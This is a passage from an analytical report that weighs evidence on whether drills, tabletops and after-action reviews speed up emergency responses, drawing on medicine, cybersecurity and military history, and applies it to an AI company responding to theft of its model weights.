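A related study is more informative about why some teams are quick. Blinded assessors watched 19 teams of six clinicians manage a simulated eclampsia case. The teams that gave the drug within ten minutes tended to declare the emergency aloud earlier and repeat instructions back more often. They also left the room less, a median of three times against six in the slower teams. Declaring the emergency is part of recognition and escalation, which the hospital timings mostly miss. The study found only a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching a slow team to do this would make it quick.

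The researchers also found no association between teams' speed and their scores on a knowledge test, their manual skills or their attitudes to safety. This is a problem for much of the research on exercises, which measures knowledge on the assumption that performance will follow.

It is less clear how long gains in simulations last. Papageorgiou and colleagues cite studies in which teams still managed a simulated haemorrhage better six months after training. They also describe a Dutch model of the costs and benefits of refresher sessions, which estimated that one refresher at the hospital would prevent about 8 adverse outcomes per 1,000 deliveries and three would prevent about 11.

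Disaster drills sometimes record times, but usually without a comparison. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills* (Bajow, Alesa and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital drill in Riyadh based on a building collapse, in which 141 staff took part and 23 volunteers acted as patients. The emergency department assessed two-thirds of the patients in under five minutes. There was no earlier drill or unpractised hospital to compare this with, so the study can't show whether the time was an improvement. The organisers had also briefed staff on the exercise ten days before.

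In the Riyadh drill, it took 17 minutes to clarify the first report of the disaster from the regional command centre. That was over three times as long as it took to assess most of the patients, even though everyone expected the drill.

### Tabletops and the problem of selection

There is much less evidence that tabletops make anyone faster. *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger, 2013) compared hospitals that took part in one statewide tabletop about hazardous materials. Hospitals that had held at least three exercises in the previous three years scored significantly higher on objective measures than those that had held fewer.

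Hospitals that exercise more may score better because they are better run. A hospital with a capable emergency manager and a director who cares about preparedness will probably hold more exercises, but it will also have clearer plans, newer phone lists and more experienced staff, so it would score well even if the exercises had no effect. Agboola and colleagues found that size and teaching status did not predict the scores, which rules out some simple explanations, but neither measures how well a hospital is managed.

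The number of recent training courses that a hospital's staff had attended was also unrelated to its score. This counts against the idea that general enthusiasm explains the whole result, because enthusiastic hospitals would probably send staff on more courses too. It is only weak evidence for exercises, though, since a hospital can send staff on courses merely to satisfy a requirement.

The finding is also limited because hospitals that held frequent exercises were shown to do well only in another exercise. People can do well in a tabletop because they know the format and can describe a plan fluently. To find out whether frequent exercises cause better responses, researchers would have to assign the number of exercises at random and then time a real task, such as staffing the command centre after an unannounced page.

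### What responders report afterwards

Studies of real disasters mostly rely on the accounts of people who were there. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed British health staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017. Of the 86 who answered, 79 had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing. The region had held a tabletop and a real-time exercise two months before the bombing. The researchers also interviewed 21 of the staff surveyed. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not. They said they knew the plan, felt confident in their roles and were able to help colleagues who had missed the exercises.

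Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence" that training and exercises improved the response, but the main measures were people's opinions of their training, their equipment, the clarity of their roles, and how well they and their organisations had performed. These opinions are good evidence that participants found the exercises useful. Nobody compared the response times of staff who had done exercises with those of staff who had not.

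Such a survey is likely to favour exercises, for several reasons. Health organisations passed a link on to their staff, and people who cared about preparedness were probably more likely to click on it. Respondents answered about three to seven months after the attack, when they knew how the response had gone and could see how closely it resembled what they had practised. The groups also differed from the start, because most of the 108 people at the tabletop were commanders, who would be expected to know the plan better than a night-shift nurse even without an exercise.

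In England, it would be hard to compare hospitals that have exercised with hospitals that never have, because the health service requires every hospital to hold a tabletop exercise each year and a live exercise every three years. Researchers could instead compare hospitals that exercised last month with those due to exercise next month, taking response times from ambulance and hospital logs rather than from memory.

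### How much the reviews add

Six reviews have gathered studies of exercises and emergency training in health care, and they mostly found the same gap. Many reviewers sort outcomes into the four levels of the Kirkpatrick model. Reaction is whether participants liked the exercise, learning is whether they know or can do more, behaviour is whether they act differently at work, and results are what changes for the organisation or its patients. Only behaviour and results bear directly on whether a real response gets faster.

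A 2017 scoping review (a broad survey of the available research) led by Skryabina found that people gained knowledge and confidence from exercises, but that it was unclear whether the gains lasted or improved real responses. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* (de Rooij, Belfroid and colleagues, 2020) covered training courses as well as exercises. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) covered disaster exercises of all kinds.

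*Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2024) compares live exercises with a cheaper format in which staff move patient symbols around whiteboards in real time. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) is a review that examines how to design better exercises and was not meant to settle whether exercises work. The sixth is Prashanth and colleagues' review of tabletop exercises for ambulance crews.

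| Review | Studies | What most studies measured | Evidence on time or real performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skryabina, 2017 | 86 | Knowledge and confidence after the exercise | "Only a few" studies reported effects on later work or real emergencies |
| de Rooij and colleagues | 62 | Reaction (45 studies) and learning (45) | 9 measured behaviour, some by self-assessment, and 4 measured change in the organisation |
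| Mahdi and colleagues | 29 | Questionnaires, debriefings and tests | A few recorded times, but inside drills |
| Ratwatte and colleagues | 36 | Observation and debriefings (17) | 5 used patient data to judge performance, but in the exercise |
| Chambers and colleagues | 15 | Participants' feedback and organisers' reflections | None analysed, because the review left out quantitative results |
| Prashanth and colleagues | 13 | Reaction (10) and learning (10) | 2 measured behaviour and 3 results |

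The numbers in the table can't be added together because the reviews overlap. For example, Chambers and colleagues searched the 86 studies from the 2017 review for ones that suited their question.

Even the few studies at the higher levels provide little evidence about speed. Prashanth and colleagues found three that reported behaviour or results. One followed hospitals' scores on preparedness measures for two years. Another reported that doctors had taken on new roles, such as preparedness coordinator, and that their hospital had kept running the course. The third is the Manchester survey, so the review's only evidence from a real mass-casualty response is what staff said about it. The survey is also doubtful evidence about tabletops, because the scenario that the review lists for it, a bombing combined with a gun attack, comes from the real-time exercise, not the tabletop.

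Only one of the 13 studies Prashanth and colleagues reviewed was a randomised trial, of 83 paramedic students in Thailand who practised sorting casualties. Eight studies scored people's performance during the exercise itself, and some of these timed how fast participants sorted casualties. The reviewers sensibly put such results in a separate category, between learning and behaviour.

Reviewers are sometimes more confident than their evidence allows. Mahdi and colleagues write that there is "no doubt" that simulation exercises are an excellent tool for improving disaster response, then call for more rigorous evaluation of them. Ratwatte and colleagues conclude that whiteboard exercises made a significant difference in a real emergency, presumably the one in Manchester. More usefully, they also found that whiteboard exercises exposed gaps in plans about as well as live exercises did. If that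 is right, an organisation can find many of the gaps in its plans without deploying equipment.

The individual studies are often of poor quality. Ten of the 15 studies in Chambers and colleagues' review describe a single exercise, often with its designers reflecting on how it went. Only six of the 15 gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

The lack of evidence does not show that tabletops fail. Few researchers have studied real responses, because disasters can't be scheduled and a survey is the easiest thing to run after an exercise. Still, the gap between what participants feel and what they do is a concern. After the drills in Hefei, 96% of trainees said they felt more confident. Their timings also improved, but a team whose timings had not changed might have given the same answer.

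### From the delivery room to an executive's decision

In the hypothetical theft of a model's weights, execution took one of the 23 hours. If drills cut that hour by 26%, as the Hefei comparison suggests, the company would save about 16 minutes. The British study found a larger reduction, 42%, and covers more of the response. A 42% cut to the six hours of escalation and execution would save 2.5 hours, or 11% of the total. If the eight-hour decision were also cut by 42%, the total saving would be 5.9 hours, or 26%. How much time drills save therefore depends largely on whether they speed up an executive's decision as much as they speed up a delivery team, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

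A midwife can usually feel or see a prolapsed cord, and there is already a guideline for what to do. The obstetrician has the authority to order a caesarean and doesn't have to weigh the operation against the hospital's revenue. Staff in a large unit handle the emergency a few times a year and find out within the hour whether they did well. By contrast, an executive who has to disconnect a data centre may be unsure that a theft has happened, will cost the company money by acting, and has almost certainly never done it before.

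An obstetric emergency most resembles the executive's problem between the moment the baby's heartbeat looks abnormal and the doctor's decision to operate. Wang and colleagues did not time this earlier interval, and they list that as a limitation because the interval depends on the obstetrician's judgement and is strongly linked to how the baby fares. The hospital timings also exclude detection, because a case enters the records only once somebody has noticed it.

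Routine tasks such as paging the on-call team or revoking a stolen password are much more like the delivery-room work, and companies can time them far more easily than hospitals can time responses to cord prolapse. The British unit needed 14 years to collect 62 cases. A company that paged its response team without warning once a week would have 52 timings after a year, enough to show whether the team was getting faster at answering, though not whether it was getting faster at deciding what to do next.

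## What cybersecurity and military training show about speed

A breach of a company's network resembles the theft of an AI model much more closely than any maternity-ward emergency does, and insurers and consultants have data on thousands of organisations that face such breaches. The armed forces have fewer records, but they have drilled repeatedly for decades and have sometimes measured the results.

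### What breaches cost and how long they last

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), which the technology company produces with the research firm Ponemon Institute, is one of the most widely quoted sources of figures on data breaches. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a trade article on the findings, the researchers drew on interviews about 602 breached organisations in 16 countries. These organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones.

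Baker Donelson, a US law firm that runs tabletop exercises for its clients, treats these numbers as a reason to invest in such exercises in its summary, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The summary gives no figure for companies that hold them. IBM also has an interest, since it cites the study to argue that AI and automation save $1.93 million per breach and sells security products that use them.

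The gap in cost between long and short breaches is not good evidence that a faster response saves money. A skilled intruder who gets into several systems will probably be harder to find and do more damage, so long breaches would cost more even if response speed made no difference.

Of the 247 days, organisations needed 183 to identify the breach and 64 to contain it. Most tabletops begin when participants learn that something is wrong, so they mainly rehearse containment. If exercises halved containment time, the average breach would be 32 days shorter, a reduction of 13%. Better monitoring could save the same 32 days by cutting identification time by about 17%.

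IBM also compared 30 factors that raise or lower the cost of a breach. Cycode, which sells software security tools, reports that building security checks into software development was associated with the largest saving, $253,805. Testing one's own defences by attacking them also ranked high. Cycode has a reason to highlight these results, and they are correlations like the others. Still, they suggest that work done before a breach matters more than a faster response to one.

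### Insurance data and the well-funded security team

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan provides a more direct comparison in *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), which compares organisations' security self-assessments with their later insurance claims. Those that regularly held tabletops and breach drills were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event than those that did not. The analysis covered thousands of organisations, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025).

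This figure measures how often serious incidents happened, not how quickly anyone responded. It is also slightly odd, because a breach drill rehearses what to do after a break-in. A fast response might stop an intrusion before it becomes expensive enough to claim for, or a drill might reveal a weakness that the company then fixes. But Tom Reagan, who leads Marsh's cyber practice, says that planning also encourages "strong control implementations", and those controls could account for some or all of the difference.

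Suppose that exercises have no effect, and that 8% of companies with well-funded security teams have a serious incident each year, compared with 12% of other companies. Well-funded teams have more time for exercises, so they are more likely to hold one. Companies that hold exercises would then have a lower rate of serious incidents, even though the exercises didn't prevent any.

| Companies | Number | Serious incidents in a year |
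| --- | --- | --- |
| Well funded, hold exercises | 300 | 24 |
| Well funded, hold none | 100 | 8 |
| Poorly funded, hold exercises | 200 | 24 |
| Poorly funded, hold none | 400 | 48 |

Of the 500 companies that hold exercises, 48 have an incident, compared with 56 of the 500 that hold none. The companies that hold exercises are therefore 14% less likely to have an incident, a slightly larger difference than Marsh found, even though the exercises had no effect.

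Marsh tracks 12 security controls, so it could check for this by comparing companies that are equally good at the other 11. It could also offer free exercises to a random half of its clients, then time the next incident in both halves. Marsh sells insurance and advice on cyber risk and says it has long advocated response planning, but it ranked planning only fifth among the controls, behind measures such as network hardening and monitoring. Risk & Insurance wrongly reported that planning ranked first.

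Large cyber exercises could supply the timings that claims data lack. In Locked Shields, which a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia organises every year, national teams defend simulated networks against a live attacking team. The EU's cybersecurity agency runs Cyber Europe, and electricity companies in North America rehearse attacks on the grid in GridEx. The public results of Locked Shields are mainly team rankings, and those of the other two are mainly lessons and recommendations. Rankings don't show whether last year's participants now decide faster. To measure that, organisers would have to publish how long each team took to decide after the first sign of an attack, over several years, alongside times for similar teams that had never taken part. Researchers could run a similar test on a small scale by timing two groups of responders in a simulated break-in, putting one group through a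 tabletop, and timing both again.

### What a review adds to practice

Researchers have studied one component of exercises, the after-action review, much more thoroughly. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 people or teams. They counted a session as a review only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, discussed a specific event, drew on more than one source of information and had no reason to fear punishment. They excluded sessions in which a coach only told people what they did wrong.

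The average effect size was 0.67. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by how much scores typically vary between people. At 0.67, the average person who had reviews did better than about 75% of those who did not.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as a 25% improvement, but their percentages match a gain in rank, from the middle of the comparison group to ahead of three-quarters of it. The gain in time could be larger or smaller than 25%. If teams take an average of 60 minutes to contain an incident and typically vary by 10 minutes, an effect of 0.67 saves about 7 minutes, or 11%. If they vary by 30 minutes, it saves 20 minutes, or 33%.

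Keiser and Arthur (2020), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)*, found a larger effect of 0.79 across 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. The effect may be larger partly because they counted different outcomes. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only measures of performance, while QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of Keiser and Arthur's work for child welfare agencies, lists attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence among the outcomes. The type of measure also made a difference within Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis, where the effect was 1.07 when people rated the performance and 0.58 when researchers used an objective measure.

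Both analyses found that reviews work better when the discussion matches what the organisation wants to improve, so a team that needs to coordinate better should review its work as a team. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that team reviews had an effect of 1.20 on measures of the whole team's performance and 0.41 on measures of individual performance. Two extreme studies produced much of that gap, and without them the 1.20 figure falls to about 0.55.

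The analyses disagree about who should lead a review. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis, reviews with a facilitator seemed three times as effective as those without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that teams did best when they led their own reviews. They also found that objective records of the event, such as video, consistently helped, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no benefit from recordings. A highly structured format helped in the military but made little difference in health care.

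Reviews in the earlier analysis took only 18 minutes on average, so an organisation that skips them to save time probably loses more than it gains. But 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations. The six from real work had a slightly smaller effect (0.56), and many of the studies did not assign people to reviews at random.

It is also doubtful whether the benefit lasts. In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022) trained Chilean students on a computer game about escaping a burning building, which awarded points for things such as getting out quickly, staying healthy and calling the fire department. A randomly chosen group had a ten-minute review after each practice session, while the rest read unrelated passages. About 12 weeks later, 84 students played again in a different building. Those who had had reviews lost slightly more of their skill and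 regained it slightly faster, but both differences were small enough to be chance.

The sample was small and the players were undergraduates. An earlier trial that Muñoz and colleagues describe was a little more encouraging, because reviews raised anaesthetists' scores by 3.5% six to nine months later. Twelve weeks is a long gap for this research but, as Muñoz and colleagues point out, short compared with the gap between annual fire drills.

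### Topgun and the air war over Vietnam

The most famous evidence for realistic practice comes from the US Navy's Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun. From 1965 to 1968, the Navy and the Air Force each shot down only about two North Vietnamese fighters for every aircraft they lost in air combat. The Navy opened Topgun during a pause in the bombing that stopped most of the fighting until 1972. Experienced combat pilots taught crews there by flying against them in aircraft that resembled the enemy's MiGs. The first class graduated in April 1969, and more than 200 naval aviators had trained there by mid-1972. The Air Force had no equivalent school.

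From January 1972 to January 1973, Navy F-4 squadrons shot down 24 MiGs and lost 2 aircraft, a ratio of 12 to 1 (Angevine, *Adapting to Disruption*, 2020). The Air Force shot down 48 and lost 24, so its ratio was still 2 to 1. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, called the air war one of the best warfare experiments ever conducted, though an unintentional one, and concluded that Topgun had caused the change in the Navy's ratio (*Training Superiority & Training Surprise*, 2001).

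It does have a comparison group, which most studies of exercises lack. The two services flew versions of the same aircraft against the same enemy and started from the same ratio. But the Navy's figure depends on two losses. If the North Vietnamese had shot down two more of its F-4s, the ratio would have been 6 to 1. The services also differed in other ways.

- The Navy had a better heat-seeking missile, which scored 23 kills in 50 firings. The Air Force's newest version scored 4 in 31 attempted launches.
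- Navy fighters flew in pairs in which both aircraft could attack. The Air Force kept an older four-plane formation in which the two wingmen mostly protected the leaders.
- Navy pilots returned for several tours. The Air Force required no pilot to serve a second tour until every pilot had served one, and by 1968 the average experience of its fighter pilots in their type of aircraft had fallen from over 500 hours to 240.
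- Navy ships off the coast tracked enemy aircraft by radar and warned the pilots. Air Force crews flew in from Thailand over land, with patchy radar cover or none.

William Sayers, a former intelligence analyst, argued in a 2018 HistoryNet article that the difference in radar warning explains most of the result. In the first seven months of 1967, Air Force fighters on air-to-air missions shot down 29 MiGs and lost only 2 of their own, without Topgun training. Their record collapsed when the North Vietnamese began guiding MiGs up behind them for a single fast pass. In August 1972 the Air Force opened a control centre called Teaball, which combined radar and intercepted radio traffic to warn crews in real time. Over the remaining months, Air Force fighters on anti-MiG patrols shot down 15 aircraft and lost one. According to Sayers, in 81% of US aircraft losses in air combat, the crew either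 didn't know about the attack or found out too late to defend themselves.

Angevine knew about most of these differences, including Teaball, and still thought training was the most important. His best evidence is that Air Force crews interviewed after the war gave training as the first reason for the Navy's success. This is opinion, but it is more persuasive than most because the crews were praising a rival. Training also contributed to some of the Navy's other advantages. Topgun instructors told pilots to avoid the unreliable radar-guided missile that both services carried. The Navy used heat-seeking missiles for 23 of its 24 kills, while the Air Force used the radar-guided one for 30 of its 48.

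Topgun probably made Navy pilots better, but nobody can say how much of the sixfold gap was due to the school. Dogfighting practice does little to help a pilot who never sees the other aircraft. Sayers' evidence therefore fits the breach data, where most of the delay comes before anyone knows there is a problem.

The Air Force's standard six-month training programme before the war included more than 100 practice missions against ground targets but only six against other aircraft. Crews flew those six against aircraft like their own, and safety rules limited how hard they could manoeuvre. Anyone counting training flights would have thought the crews were well prepared. A regulator might make the same mistake if it counted an AI company's exercises without checking what they covered.

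### How much of this a yearly tabletop contains

Topgun, the fire game and the delivery-room drills had people attempt a task repeatedly and find out quickly and accurately how well they did. The Defense Science Board attributes the success of the US combat training centres that followed Topgun to the same features. Each centre has a skilled opposing force that uses the enemy's tactics, instruments that record what happened, and frank reviews, and it expects the visiting unit to fail. The board noted that recordings stopped the first person to reach the blackboard after a mock dogfight from telling the story his way.

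A typical tabletop has very little of this. In the Australian guide's one-hour exercise, participants discuss one scenario and make perhaps five or six decisions. There is no record of whether the decisions would have worked, so the review depends on what the facilitator and the most senior person in the room believe. Even in war games with an active opponent, commanders have sometimes overruled results they disliked.

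Feedback from an unrealistic test can be worse than no feedback. Before the Vietnam War, operational tests predicted that the radar-guided missile would hit its target 71% of the time. In the first years of the war, fewer than 9% of those fired destroyed their target. The testers had fired carefully maintained missiles at drones that flew high and did not manoeuvre, and they had blamed any failure on poor maintenance or a badly run test. A company could become just as overconfident if it rehearses a model theft with a cooperative intruder and with every executive awake and in the office.

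Infrequent practice is another problem. The Defense Science Board describes an analysis of 241 practice bombing runs by Navy pilots. After 14 hours of flying at a specialised school, their average miss fell from about 200 feet to 60, with more than half of the improvement coming in the first four hours. Forty-five days after they left, they were no more accurate than before the course. If skills faded at the same rate in an incident team that practised once a year, the team would be without the benefit for about 320 days of the year.

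Accurate bombing is a physical skill, and it may fade faster than the memory of who has the authority to disconnect a data centre. Lost skill can also return quickly. When Navy crews bombed Iraq in 1998, about four months after training, they hit 40% of their targets on the first night and 70% on the third. In training, crews had not reached 70% until the third week. The board admits that these data are less clean than the Vietnam figures. A company could also lose its model in one night, before its staff had time to relearn.

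General Motors had a similar problem with car repairs. It spent four years training half of its mechanics, then found no difference between their repairs and those of mechanics who had not attended. The company said this was because its cars had become so reliable that a mechanic might not see the same fault again for months, by which time he had forgotten the lesson. It began testing an electronic manual that guided mechanics through repairs as they worked.

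The manual is encouraging for planners who would rather improve the plan than train people. A company that expects to face a model theft once in ten years can't keep its staff at peak skill, but it can write a one-page checklist for the engineer on duty to follow. The board's report is not a neutral source on training, since the board included training specialists and recommended restoring and expanding the training centres. The board also concedes that its evidence is more anecdotal than it would have liked.

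Some stages of an AI incident allow the kind of practice that Topgun offered. Weekly paging tests are one example. A company could also train engineers to recognise data theft by mixing records of simulated thefts with harmless transfers, asking the engineers to tell them apart, and giving them the right answer straight away. The executive's decision is much harder to practise, because if the company cuts off access and nothing bad happens, it may never find out whether the shutdown was necessary.

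## Whether exercises correct an institution's bias or rehearse it

In an exercise, the organisers rather than real events determine whether a decision turns out to be wrong, and they usually work for the institution whose plan they are testing. So although an exercise can expose an institution's bias, it can also let staff practise that bias and become more confident in it. Two famous war games and a series of British pandemic exercises show how a sponsor's assumptions can shape the result, although the sponsors' choices are more defensible than most accounts suggest.

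### The umpire at Midway

In the first four days of May 1942, Japan's senior naval commanders met aboard the battleship Yamato to rehearse their attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome ran the game. The officer playing the Americans sent bombers from the atoll against the Japanese carriers, and an umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink the Akagi and the Kaga. Ugaki reduced the nine hits to three, which kept the Akagi afloat. The Kaga was still ruled sunk, but it reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. A month after the rehearsal, American aircraft destroyed both ships and a third carrier on the first day of the real battle.

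In the usual version, which the US Navy repeats in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what their admiral later did, and the umpire ruled it "impossible". If that is right, the Japanese navy had an accurate warning and dismissed it.

Rob Doane, a museum curator, is more sceptical in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). The game's bombers flew from land. In the real battle, land-based B-17s aimed dozens of bombs at the carriers from high altitude and hit nothing, because such bombers could not hit a fast, turning ship. Ugaki therefore had good reason to reject nine hits. The story also depends on one witness, the pilot Fuchida Mitsuo, who published it in 1951 for Japanese readers critical of their wartime leaders. Historians have since shown that several of his other stories were false, including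 his claim to have attended the Japanese surrender.

One overruled dice roll is weak evidence of bias. Fuchida also recalled that Ugaki often set aside the umpires' rulings, and that every operation in the game, from Midway to Hawaii, succeeded without the slightest difficulty. That pattern would be much stronger evidence, because an umpire who corrects only implausible results should sometimes correct one that favours his own side.

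Ugaki could also have rejected the nine hits and still asked what the fleet would do if it lost two carriers some other way. An AI company's facilitator faces a similar choice when an engineer objects that an attack in the scenario could never get past the company's defences. The engineer may be right about that attack, but the executives still need to practise deciding what to do after a successful one.

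### A scripted victory

Millennium Challenge 2002 left far better records. Congress ordered the exercise, which cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people, some at live training sites and others in linked computer simulations. The US Joint Forces Command organised it to test new ideas about fighting quickly with superior information. A Blue team of 350 played the US forces of 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led a Red team of 90 that played a hostile power in the Gulf. Before the exercise, General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, promised "free play" and said Red could win.

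According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), Blue sent an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender, so Van Riper expected an attack and struck first. He fired missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships while speedboats full of explosives rushed the American fleet. Within five or ten minutes, Red had sunk 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. Kernan then had the ships refloated, because thousands of real troops were still waiting to practise a landing.

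A U.S. Naval Institute (2002) columnist soon compared the episode with Midway. But restarting a game after a disaster is normal, and Van Riper objected more to the organisers' later interventions, which he listed in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002).

- The organisers officially counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. They had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue.
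- From 29 July, they sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and if that failed, the organisers planned to turn the defences off.
- Under one version of the night-time rules, Blue could start a fight but Red could not.
- When Blue lacked the forces to capture four islands, the organisers had Red's troops on two of them surrender.
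- Blue could not find Red's commander, so the organisers scripted his location each day until his scheduled death on 9 August.

According to Zenko, Van Riper already thought the new ideas were dangerous and set out to win to show it, so he was not a neutral witness.

Kernan replied to the criticism at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). His best argument was that Blue's simulated fleet was within sight of the enemy, when the Navy would normally have kept it beyond the horizon. The real ships in the exercise had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because these kept attacking civilian traffic. The sinking is therefore poor evidence of how a real fleet would have fared.

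Kernan also pointed out that he had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. A real commander would wait for nerve gas to clear from a landing site or land elsewhere, but neither was possible in the exercise, so the organisers forbade Red to use the gas. He said Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an ordinary exercise, and he denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance.

Joint Forces Command later undermined that denial by acknowledging in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that "the end state was scripted" to ensure a Blue victory.

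A shortage of aircraft is a reasonable excuse for scripting a landing, but a scripted landing isn't evidence that the new ideas work. Van Riper graded each restriction by how much it damaged the assessment, from minimal to very significant, and doubted that any scripted event could count as evidence. The organisers did not approve every concept, however. Zenko writes that officials told reporters every major concept had been validated, but Kernan said at his briefing that two of the four main ones were not ready.

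Some participants also learned a lot from the exercise. B. B. Bell, the general who commanded Blue, admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy" and later set up at least 20 red teams, groups that look for weaknesses by playing the enemy. Outsiders had less chance to learn because the Pentagon released only part of Van Riper's report, after a request that took eleven years and reviews by five agencies, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that seeks the release of secret records.

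An AI company could adopt Van Riper's method with almost no extra work. Whenever organisers overrule a result or forbid a move, they would record why and which side the decision helped. If nearly all of these decisions helped the side defending the company's plan, nobody should cite the exercise as proof that the plan works.

### The wrong pandemic

If an exercise's scenario avoids awkward questions, participants don't have to challenge the institution's assumptions. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett (2024), *Module 1 report*). The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was designed for influenza.

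In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal built around four simulated meetings of the UK government's crisis committee. In the scenario, an influenza pandemic affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise produced bad news for its sponsors, who learned that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic.

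But Hallett found a "fundamental flaw" in Cygnus, that it considered only influenza and the scenario in front of the players. The scenario also began in the seventh week of the pandemic, so players could not practise stopping the virus early. Before Covid-19, no exercise in any of the UK's four nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

Influenza was a sensible choice for Cygnus. Theresa May, then prime minister, called it the greatest risk the country faced, and Hallett accepts that any exercise has to favour some risks over others. Starting the exercise in the seventh week of the outbreak did more harm than choosing influenza, because hundreds of British officials practised coping with an outbreak without being asked whether they could have contained it. Officials in South Korea and Taiwan believed they could halt the spread of a new virus with the right infrastructure,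 and Hallett saw this as one of the most striking differences from the UK.

The government had come close to asking this eight months earlier, during Exercise Alice in February 2016. Officials discussed an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus, that grew from three patients to 50 cases with about 650 possible contacts. They also discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people, and asked for a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never completed the comparison. Nobody there or at the public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how the UK might stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

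Hallett recommends that outside experts act as a red team while officials are still planning an exercise. This makes sense because people who share an assumption are unlikely to write a scenario that contradicts it. She also wants exercises to cover the first outbreak through several waves of infection.

The UK government's next big rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus in 2025, used an invented enterovirus from a fictional island and covered emergence and containment as well as mitigation, according to a statement to Parliament. The government has promised a full report by winter 2026. Pegasus addressed the omissions that Covid-19 had made obvious, but it is harder to tell whether the planners are now better at spotting omissions before a disaster.

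An AI company can make the same mistake by opening every tabletop with a confirmed theft. Its executives will become skilled at responding when they are certain, but they will never practise deciding whether to take a product offline on a strong suspicion.

### Training people to resist bias

Psychologists have tried to reduce bias directly by training people to notice and correct it. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two Pittsburgh experiments on single training sessions, funded by a US intelligence research agency. The experiments covered six biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. In total, 481 people completed the laboratory session. The researchers randomly assigned about two-thirds of them to play a detective game for roughly an hour and the rest to watch a half-hour video.

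The game led players into biased judgements. Each level ended with what the designers called an after-action review, which showed players how biased they had been and gave them practice problems with immediate feedback.

| Training | Fall in bias score straight afterwards | Fall after two or three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
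| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for an hour of training, but some faded more than others. The game's effect on confirmation bias fell from 1.09 to 0.58 over two months. Right after training, people who had watched the video were better at identifying biases than people who had played the game, but they gave more biased answers. A company that trains its executives with a slideshow about cognitive bias may get the same result.

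The experiments had no untrained group, and everyone took similar tests before and after training, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the questions. Several of the researchers had helped produce the games, although an independent team checked their analysis.

A laboratory test also reminds people to watch for bias, which a normal working day does not. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) removed that reminder in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Graduate students at the business school HEC Paris signed up to play the first of the two games. One of their ordinary classes also included an unannounced case about a motor-racing team, which some students received before playing the game and others after. Nobody told them that the game and the case were connected.

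The case is modelled on the decision to launch the Challenger. The student leads a racing team on a cold day and must either race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw, which is certain to be costly. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and looks inconclusive on its own. A second graph, with a different scale, shows the races without failures. A student can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold only by comparing the two.

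Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had already played the game. That is a drop of 13 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. Sellier and colleagues report a 29% drop in their abstract, which doesn't match these numbers. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 25 points.

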